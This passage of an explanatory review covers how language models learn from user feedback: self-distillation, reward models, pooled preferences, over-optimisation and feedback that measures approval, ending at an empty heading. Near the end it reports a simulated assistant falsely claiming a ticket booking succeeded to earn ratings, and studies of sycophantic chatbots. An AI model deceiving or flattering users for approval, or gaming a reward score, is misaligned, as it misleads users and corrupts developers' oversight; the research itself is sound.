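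The user's profile had three settings (concise or detailed, casual or professional, beginner or expert). The model could not have inferred them from the requests or by reviewing its own summaries. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. A general benefit from extra training could not explain changes in opposite directions. These results are good evidence that training can put information from a user's messages into the model's weights.

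These results are weaker evidence about people. The simulated user always had the same tastes and commented only on those, and the judge used the same profile and was told to ignore factual accuracy. A summary could therefore win by being short and friendly even if it got the post wrong. Putting the profile in the original model's prompt worked about as well as training, so a developer may not need to change the weights when someone's preferences fit in a sentence.

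A further test used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user and judge because smaller models were unreliable at playing more complicated users. The researchers introduced three compatible preferences one at a time, with 500 exchanges for each. Qwen3-8B learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

Training one model on many people's messages is harder because their preferences may conflict. Suppose a model answers requests for pasta with a meat recipe 80% of the time. A fifth of users then ask for a vegan version, which lowers the hindsight policy's probability of a meat recipe to 1%. Other users' messages leave it at 80%. If the hindsight policy stayed fixed throughout training, the loss would be lowest when the model gave a meat recipe about 55% of the time. The model would then offer a vegan recipe almost half the time, without being any better at predicting who wanted one. The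 loss averages log-probabilities, so a few strong objections can outweigh many neutral replies.

### What training achieves without the feedback

Jin and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on real conversations. They kept the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B write new answers in place of ChatGPT's. When a user's next message contained feedback, Llama used it to rewrite its answer, and the researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation to favour the rewrite over the original. In a control version, Llama wrote a new answer without seeing the feedback or the earlier answer.

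In UserEval, the first test in the table, OpenAI's o3 judges how a particular user would rate an answer, based on that user's past conversations. The other two are general benchmarks that also use model judges.

| Test | Before training | Trained on rewrites without feedback | Trained on rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
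| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The version without feedback achieved about 96% of the improvement on the general benchmarks and 71% on UserEval. Most of what looks like learning from users in a before-and-after comparison can therefore come from the rest of the procedure. Feedback made more difference when the test concerned a particular person's wishes, which are what a model is least able to infer.

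Even the difference on UserEval is hard to attribute to feedback alone. The control removed the earlier answer as well as the user's comment, and having a draft to improve may help even without feedback. Some of the gain could also come from longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the version with feedback led by 38.5 to 31.0 before the adjustment for length, but by only half a point after it.

This experiment may also underestimate the value of feedback, because users had reacted to ChatGPT's answers, and Llama's replacements may not have had the same faults. For example, a request for more statistics makes less sense when the answer already contains them.

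The results also depended on a reward model, which removed rewrites that scored below the originals. A further filter removed low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain from training on feedback fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the user-based test, and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the general benchmarks. Much of the useful signal may have come from the reward model's choice of examples, which can reflect earlier human judgements.

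Jin and colleagues also trained with a reward model that scored 64 candidate answers to each request. Information about individual users again helped mainly with personalisation. Adding a summary of the user's history to the reward model's input raised the final model's personalisation score from 52.7 to 61.0, but barely changed its scores on AlpacaEval (77.9 against 77.0) and Arena-Hard (64.3 against 64.4).

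Ten participants each judged 50 turns and preferred the model trained on feedback-based rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time. This is evidence that training helped, but they didn't compare that model with the version trained without feedback.

For maths, the researchers simulated users who pointed to a mistake without correcting it, for example by saying that step 3 seemed wrong. After training on these comments, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. No real user wrote the comments, but the most valuable information in them, which step was wrong, came from human annotators. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same problems without the comments.

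### Written criticism and simple verdicts

Training can also teach a model to use feedback without making it much better at answering when it has none. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a written criticism after its first attempt at a problem and let it try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts did little to improve the first. On logic puzzles about who is lying, first-attempt accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on single attempts with no criticism.

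They then tried two ways of using the criticism to improve the model's first attempt. One trained the model to give its revised answer straight away, which raised accuracy on the puzzles to 80.2%. The other trained it to predict the criticism, which raised accuracy to 88.0%. The gains were smaller on a standard set of maths problems, where the two methods scored 54.8% and 56.7%, compared with 52.6% for training on single attempts.

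Whether a model learns from criticism can depend on the details of the training method. Reinforcement learning often compares an answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If criticism makes 95% of revisions correct, all the revisions in a group of eight will be correct 66% of the time. Each revision's reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if its first attempts are still poor. Song and colleagues avoided this by comparing each revision's reward with the average reward of the first attempts.

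To test whether the detail in the criticism mattered, the researchers replaced each criticism with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. Models trained to give their revised answers straight away did worse with these verdicts on both the puzzles and the maths problems, so the detail had a lasting effect beyond that of the verdict. The critic was Qwen3-235B, a language model with about 29 times as many weights as the learner, so the experiment shows that a knowledgeable critic helps but doesn't test whether a human one would.

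The form of feedback can matter as much as its content. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights learned maths by a method much like SDPO. The extra text in the prompt was either a correct reference solution or a step-by-step correction of the model's own attempt. Average accuracy was 30.6% with reference solutions and 35.8% with corrections, compared with 19.7% for reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards.

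The critic that wrote the corrections could see the reference solution, so their better results probably didn't come from extra information about the right answer. Kara and Ersoy found that a reference solution lowered the probability of tokens throughout the model's attempt, even when every step was correct, because its wording was different. The corrections repeated the correct steps and changed only the faulty ones, so the negative advantages were concentrated near the errors. The test had 30 problems, and they reported each method's best result from several points in training, so the exact difference is uncertain.

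The same problem could affect feedback from users. Someone who pastes in their own version of a paragraph may be objecting to only one false sentence, but SDPO could also shift the model towards the rest of their wording. A short comment on the false sentence might correct the error with less effect on the model's wording.

### Updating a model while people use it

The WildChat experiments trained models on old conversations, whereas the system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a model during use. It is named after OpenClaw, a program that performs tasks on a user's computer. After each user reply, a second model votes on whether the previous response was good, bad or unclear. If the reply contains a usable correction, the second model also turns it into a short hint. Training combines the votes with a self-distillation method in which the hint replaces the user's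 full message.

A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that their opening request didn't mention. For instance, the student wanted homework without bold text or numbered lists. The researchers counted sessions until the first response from the model being trained satisfied the user three times in a row. The table gives averages for the three users.

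| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in the prompt (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints worked better together, apparently because votes are available after almost every response, while hints are rarer but more detailed. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than using Mem0, a system that stores notes about the user. Training had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. The preferences were simple enough to check by looking for bold text, counting tokens or searching for phrases such as "well done!", so the session counts may not apply to subtler preferences.

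Repeated updates can also cause harm that a single round of training may not reveal. Kongsilp followed small models through 127 simulated runs lasting two weeks to a year. Each night, the model trained on that day's attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then got worse over the following weeks, whether or not its prompt included the user's words.

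When a separate reader of users' reactions mistook polite thanks for approval, three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training on failures that users had been courteous about. For two weeks, an improved version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. By day 60 it still let few failures through, but it accepted so few examples that it did no better than self-judging. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples had a correlation of −0.81 with the final result.

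The users in Kongsilp's study and the OpenClaw tests were simulated, and none of these studies measured a commercial product that updates its weights from customers' reactions. Kongsilp's survey of earlier work mentions chatbots that learned from feedback collected in deployment, and a machine translation system for which users' implicit reactions were more useful than star ratings. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from letting a live model learn continually from its users, but they didn't test this. A live model would receive complaints about its current mistakes, which old logs can't provide. It would also be exposed to users who reward flattery or deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

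### An experiment to isolate what people contribute

To measure the human contribution, a developer could train the same starting model four times on the same requests and answers, with the same number of updates, changing only the message that follows each answer:

- **Real follow-ups.** Each answer keeps the message its own user wrote.
- **Shuffled follow-ups.** Each answer gets a message that a user wrote about a different answer. The messages still sound like real users, but they no longer contain information about the answer or the person who requested it.
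- **Model-written follow-ups.** The model in training reads the request and the answer and writes what the user might say next. These messages contain only what the model could have inferred by itself.
- **No follow-up.** With SDPO, an empty message would leave the weights unchanged. A fixed sentence asking the model to improve its answer would be a better control, since it prompts a revision without providing any information about the user.

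Suppose, hypothetically, that models trained on real messages beat the starting model 58% of the time, compared with 56% for model-written messages, 55% for the fixed sentence and 51% for shuffled messages. Most of the benefit would then come from getting the model to reconsider its answers, and real messages would add only two points over model-written ones. If model-written messages reached only 52%, real ones would add six points. The published before-and-after results are consistent with either case.

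The table shows which parts of this experiment each study includes. None reports shuffled follow-ups among its main comparisons.

| Study | Real follow-ups | Model-written follow-ups | Trained without follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on fresh answers |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, WildChat | Yes | No | Only the imitation check |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal preferences | No | Yes | No |
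| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | Yes | No | Yes, also without the earlier answer |
| Jin and colleagues, maths | No | Simulated, using human error labels | No |
| Song and colleagues, written criticism | No | Yes, from a larger model | Yes, with rewards only |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw | No | Yes | No |

Wang and colleagues tested randomly chosen hints, which raised the average number of sessions from about 12.5 to 16.1 with a larger model. But they chose among hints from the same user's reply, so the hints still concerned the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected examples of unrelated messages, which are closer to shuffling, but they didn't train a model on such messages.

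Shuffling is a more demanding test when it swaps messages between people who made nearly the same request. If a complaint about a program follows a pasta recipe, the model can easily identify it as irrelevant and ignore it. If a vegan's complaint followed a meat-eater's recipe, a model serving everyone would receive almost the same training as before, while a model personalised to each user would learn the wrong preferences. Comparing how the swap affects the two models would show how much of the benefit depended on knowing who had complained.

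The result also depends on which model writes the artificial messages. A stronger model might contribute knowledge that the trained model lacks, and the experiment would then test whether another model can replace people, not whether the trained model could have done without them. Testing both requires separate runs. The artificial messages should also match the real ones in length and in how often they contain criticism, because simulated users tend to give more detail than people do.

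The test needs to be large enough to detect a small effect. If the model trained on real messages won 52% of direct comparisons with the one trained on artificial messages, the developer would need about 2,500 comparisons to put the result two standard errors above chance. The developer would also need to train each version several times, since two runs on identical data can differ by a point or two. Results should be reported separately for requests with a shared standard and for requests that depend on the person, and the original users should judge the personal ones where possible. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the four versions would be much harder to tell apart on requests with a shared standard than on personal ones.

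## What a reward model keeps of the feedback

RLHF passes on people's judgements only through preference comparisons and a reward model's scores. Either step can lose information, so a model trained on human feedback may still lack some of what people told its developer. Self-distillation methods such as SDPO instead put the user's own words into the training prompt.

The table follows the correction about the misplaced museum through these steps.

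| Stage | What remains of the correction |
|---|---|
| The traveller's message | Which museum is wrong, where it is, and that its replacement should be in Lisbon |
| Preference comparison | The revised plan is better than the original |
| Reward model | Plans that resemble the revised one, in whatever respects the reward model has picked up, get higher scores |
| Trained language model | A tendency to write plans that score well |

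### How much a comparison can carry

A choice between two answers has only two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. It carries that much only if the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the annotator never makes a mistake. If the contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues made independent errors, their 72.6% agreement implies that each was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Each choice then leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about which answer is better, so it supplies only 0.36 bits.

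The amount of information per comparison varies with the annotators and the material. A second group of contractors, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, which implies 0.44 bits. Variation in difficulty also raises the average information. If half the comparisons were coin tosses and contractors agreed on 95% of the others, overall agreement would still be about 72.6%, but the average comparison would carry 0.42 bits.

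A ranking contains less information than its comparisons would if they were independent. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but many of them follow from the others, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT data had come with a perfect ranking of nine answers, the rankings would have contained at most about 76 kilobytes of information.

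A written correction can carry much more information than a comparison. Suppose the Lisbon plan names 30 places, any of which could be the wrong one, and the misplaced museum could be in any of eight cities. Identifying the museum supplies 4.9 bits and naming its city supplies another 3, which together equal about 22 comparisons at 0.36 bits each. The model may already have some of this information, which would make the conditional information smaller, but the same is true of comparisons.

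A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone choosing between mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. If they say they chose one for its colour and shape, that suggests they don't care about weight. The choice alone would fit a preference for any of the three features or a combination of them.

Collecting more votes makes up only slowly for not having the annotators' reasons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority choice of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some may have given way to a colleague, but discussion seems to have settled many disagreements that more votes would have left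 open.

Comparisons also don't record whether either answer was any good. A traveller who receives two plans with the same mistake can choose the less bad one, but the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent plans. Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, so the comparisons give no reason to think that an answer scoring 5 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 3 on another.

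In practice, the scores aren't arbitrary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, and averaged the scores for each prompt. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor given only the prompt explained 46–59% of the variation in these averages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models learn a common scale because their training data has many prompts with few answers each. If so, the absolute level of a score comes from how the reward model generalises, not from anything an annotator reported.

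### Pooling people who want different things

The rise from 72% to 77% is about what independent mistakes would produce. But the same rise would appear if annotators made no mistakes and about 17% of people preferred the less popular answer in each comparison. Someone who sees only anonymous choices can't tell these cases apart, and the reward model treats them alike.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when people's choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who the annotator was, what they knew and which instructions they were following. The paper proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people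 prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to represent any set of scores.

This rule can rank one answer first even when most people prefer another. Suppose 100 people ask for a pasta recipe. Of these, 60 eat meat and rank three recipes bacon, tomato, tofu. The other 40 are vegetarians and rank them tomato, tofu, bacon. The table shows how many people prefer each recipe to each of the others.

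| Recipe | Over bacon | Over tomato | Over tofu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tomato | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tofu | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Tomato gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer bacon to it. With bacon's score set to 0, the best fit gives tomato 0.31 and tofu −1.24. Under the formula, those scores imply that 58% of people prefer tomato to bacon, but 40% do.

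Tomato may be a sensible compromise, since everyone can eat it, but it wins only because tofu was among the recipes. If annotators had compared only bacon and tomato, bacon would have scored higher. The meat-eaters could also make bacon win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer tofu to tomato, bacon would average 60%, tofu 50% and tomato 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive to lie whenever a developer pools their choices.

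Here the reward model has lost the information about who wanted what. A single score for the bacon recipe can't be right for both groups, and more comparisons from anonymous annotators wouldn't fix this.

Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the rest. Its average value is +1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so training would teach the assistant to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. The missing information would have to come from another source, such as ratings or a written comment from a student who needed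 the grant.

If hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, as ordinary carelessness might, the reward model's ranking of answers matches their average benefit. Pooling people's feedback is therefore fairly safe when they share a standard but apply it imperfectly. It does the most damage to personal requests, where people's own messages give a model the most information.

A reward model's scores can at least show that the feedback data leaves out something that affected the annotators' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when they trained on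 the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when they combined the two without recording which was which.

Combining the data also made the reward model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. On these prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range of predicted scores cut the rate to 13.4% in the best version, but lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by two percentage points. This method makes the reward model more cautious where people disagreed, but doesn't recover their reasons for disagreeing.

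### Whether fitting a reward model can add anything

Direct preference optimisation does without a separate reward model, yet RLHF, which uses one, often works better. This is surprising if a reward model only loses information from the feedback. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain it.

The data-processing inequality implies that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Using the reward model to score new answers from the language model adds no human judgement. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training a language model through a reward model has the same best solution as training it directly on the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

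In practice, the two methods gave different results. The researchers trained small language models to summarise online posts, using the same comparisons and the same optimiser for both methods. The direct method trained on the original pairs. For the indirect method, they fitted a reward model to those pairs, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring summary to the lowest. The indirect method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used fewer human comparisons. It even improved a model already trained directly on the same comparisons.

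They then looked for evidence against the most obvious explanations:

- **More data to train on.** New answers might make training easier even if they contain no new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate answers brought almost no improvement.
- **A wider range of examples.** Reward models might make better use of varied comparisons. But the indirect method still improved the directly trained model when all the comparisons came from one model's answers.
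- **Better behaviour on unfamiliar answers.** Separate reward models did pick better summaries from new samples. However, they were also more accurate on familiar comparisons, so this only raises the question of why they learned more from the same data.

Their preferred explanation depends on the verification gap. A rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a procedure for writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. The reward model learns the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write summaries that satisfy it. A language model trained directly on the feedback has to learn the more complicated procedure from the same limited data.

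This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by limiting summaries to two words, and the indirect method gained only about one percentage point. They then replaced human taste with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Anyone able to grade by that measure would have the reference summary and could copy it, and the indirect method brought no gain.

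These tests are good evidence that the advantage depends on the task, but the evidence that simplicity is the cause is more indirect. Swamy and colleagues found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries nearly as well as a large one, but they didn't measure how complicated the learned rules were. They present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

Fitting a reward model therefore adds no Shannon information to the comparisons, but it can make more of their information usable. It probably also captures some kinds of human judgement better than others. A reward model biased towards simple rules will readily learn that people like clear summaries, but it may need many more examples to learn that they want a blunt tone in a complaint and a gentle one in a condolence letter.

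### Training too hard against the score

The indirect method works only while the reward model gives high scores to good answers. Over-optimisation is training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-weight "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, optimised against those models, and checked the results with the gold model.

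They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting version by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The improvement in the gold score, R, followed these formulas:

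- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and its data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the improvement is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, with an improvement of 1. Choosing the best of 60,000 would reduce the improvement to 0.66, even though the winning answer would have a higher score. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

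Random errors explain part of this. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting the highest score partly selects for high noise. When both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. But under those assumptions true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score, so the observed fall must have another cause, such as errors that become larger or more systematic in unusual answers.

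In that region, the reward model lacks the objections people would have raised to the strange answers that optimisation found. In this experiment, the usual KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It gave no better quality for the same distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The reward models had evidently learned what they could from the existing judgements, so further improvement required new ones.

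The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits those results well too.

More recent work has clarified how much additional comparisons are worth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

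gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons limits optimisation because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. At most, optimisation can find the best relevant answer among those people compared, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws.

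If p is 0.01, the limit is 2.9σ with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much feedback raises it by 45%. The formula also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with log(pM), because a smaller value wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of people and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest trained model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable quality, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57.1% for one that grew in proportion to M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger trained models. The pattern held after the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

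The returns from additional comparisons therefore diminish quickly, at least when nobody chooses the pairs to target the model's weaknesses. The proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how good the answers are, and it doesn't cover corrections, which can describe a better answer than any the model has written. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' used a single reward model, with a single standard, as the source of truth. The results therefore don't include the information lost when a developer pools feedback from real annotators with different aims.

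### What current preference data records

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined what people's choices between pairs of answers in seven widely used datasets have in common. The researchers converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its content, subtracted one list in each pair from the other, and trained a network to express the difference using 32 features, of which about four applied to any one pair. GPT-5 then described each feature in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems.

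The table lists some of the features and the change in win rate associated with each. LMArena is a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and Community Alignment is a collection of conversations about people's values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
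| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

On average, these few features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. A short list of general habits therefore accounts for most of what a reward model can predict about subjective choices. Adding the prompt to the answers didn't improve the researchers' predictions. The researchers suggest that this is because an answer usually reveals what the prompt asked for. Another explanation could be that many choices depend on qualities people like in almost any answer.

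These are correlations, so a feature may only accompany what people cared about. But there is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons, since 60.4% of annotators' written explanations of their choices matched at least one feature of the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features.

The datasets contradict one another, most obviously on refusals. A developer who combines LMArena votes with Anthropic's data creates hidden context, because the reward model isn't told which group each choice came from. Movva and colleagues found that relabelling LMArena's harmful examples improved a reward model's safety results by 37% without harming its overall performance. Such relabelling is reasonable, but it replaces the voters' choices with the developer's own preferences.

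A dataset also can't show a preference about something that never varies among its answers. If every recipe in a dataset contains meat, even thousands of comparisons won't show how many annotators were vegetarian. Community Alignment used the same annotator instructions as PRISM, an earlier dataset, but obtained its answers differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers expressing different values, and these differed more in substance.

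Length causes a similar problem. Suppose people like thorough answers, and the thorough answers in the data are usually long. A reward model that favours length will predict their choices well, and no comparison in the data will show that it has learned the wrong thing. Once training starts, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers, so length no longer indicates thoroughness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. In its experiments, correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

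The comparisons in these cases are accurate, but they don't record why people chose as they did. One comment such as "I liked this because it covered the opening hours" would show that the person valued thoroughness rather than length, whereas more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the confusion between the two.

### Reward models that use words

If much of the loss comes from reducing a judgement to a number, a reward model that writes its judgement in words might keep more of the feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the usual kind, which outputs a score, from generative reward models, which write out a judgement and can reason about it first. A third kind is implicit in direct preference optimisation, which treats the language model's own probabilities as scores. Implicit reward models are generally worse at judging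 answers than explicit ones, according to the survey.

A generative reward model can use information that a set of comparisons cannot record. Its prompt could include the user's complaint, a checklist or a note that the user is vegetarian. It could then score the bacon recipe low for that user and high for another.

Zhong and colleagues describe several projects that have language models write criticisms of the answers in a comparison, then train reward models on those criticisms. The criticisms may help in the same way as a model's own reasoning, by making better use of information the model already has. But an invented explanation of why someone preferred an answer can't restore the person's actual reason, and a plausible but wrong one could make matters worse.

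The same limit applies to methods that summarise comparisons in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of preferences into a short list of written principles that a developer can inspect for bias. The list itself only describes the pattern in the choices. A person who reads "prefer longer answers" can see the problem and delete the line, and this inspection adds human information the comparisons lacked.

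Other designs preserve particular parts of the feedback. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can record that step 3 was wrong, which a score for the whole answer would lose. According to Zhong and colleagues, people's labels for individual steps are expensive, and automatic substitutes can be unreliable. A model that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer can represent a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of separate scores can fit. Swamy and colleagues point out that such cycles may arise when a developer pools people with different views.

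Changing how the reward model works doesn't help much if the language model still receives only a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines six kinds of explicit feedback, including corrections and descriptions, but argues that most other kinds must eventually become an explicit reward signal. A generative reward model could read a detailed complaint, reason about it correctly and then score the answer 4 out of 10. The language model would then have to find out by trial and error how to earn a 7. In the logic puzzle and maths experiments by Song and colleagues, models trained on written criticism did better than models that received only a verdict on each answer, which suggests that the detail is worth passing on to the language model.

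That result came from a model critic, so it leaves open how much human information generative reward models would preserve. A direct test would train a scoring model and a generative one on the same conversations, giving the generative model access to people's own corrections. Both would predict which revisions new users preferred. A third version should use model-written reasons in place of people's corrections. If it did as well as the generative model with human corrections, any improvement over the scoring model would have come from the reasoning, not from the corrections.

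## When feedback measures approval rather than benefit

Preserving what people said about an answer helps only if their reactions were a good guide to its quality. Feedback can contain new information and still be a poor guide. For example, a user might give the wrong answer a thumbs-up that the model could not have predicted.

Conditional information is always about a particular target, so a thumbs-up can establish whether the user liked an answer but reveal very little about whether it helped them. The amount of information also doesn't depend on whether the feedback favors the better or the worse answer. An annotator who picks the worse of two answers 84% of the time supplies as much information as one who picks the better answer 84% of the time. A developer who knew the first annotator's tendency could reverse the choices, but one who took them at face value would make the model worse.

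### Four measures of success

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which an assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error message that the user can't see. The user tends to give the assistant a bad rating if it reports the error, but is pleased if it claims that the booking succeeded. The simulation stopped at the rating, and the table extends the scenario past that point.

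| Measure | How a developer could observe it | After a false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | A thumbs-up or thanks | The user is pleased |
| Continued use | The user replies, or comes back next week | Probably normal until the day of travel |
| Correctness | The booking system's records | There is no booking |
| Later benefit | Whether the user gets to travel | The user is stranded at the airport |

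For a birthday poem, the same four measures mostly agree, so a quick reaction is an easy and reasonable substitute for the rest. They diverge when the user can't see a relevant fact, when the consequences arrive later, or when the truth is unwelcome.

### Approval of flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or beneficial. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was less accommodating.

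People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who measured only approval and intended use would have chosen the sycophantic version.

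The experiment doesn't establish that the sycophantic version did harm. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than later behaviour, and nobody heard the other side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Its 804 participants each imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Reading a sycophantic answer made them 28% less willing to repair the relationship, compared with 10% in the live conversations, and they too rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher.

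Such answers are common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had voted that the poster was at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

### The GPT-4o update

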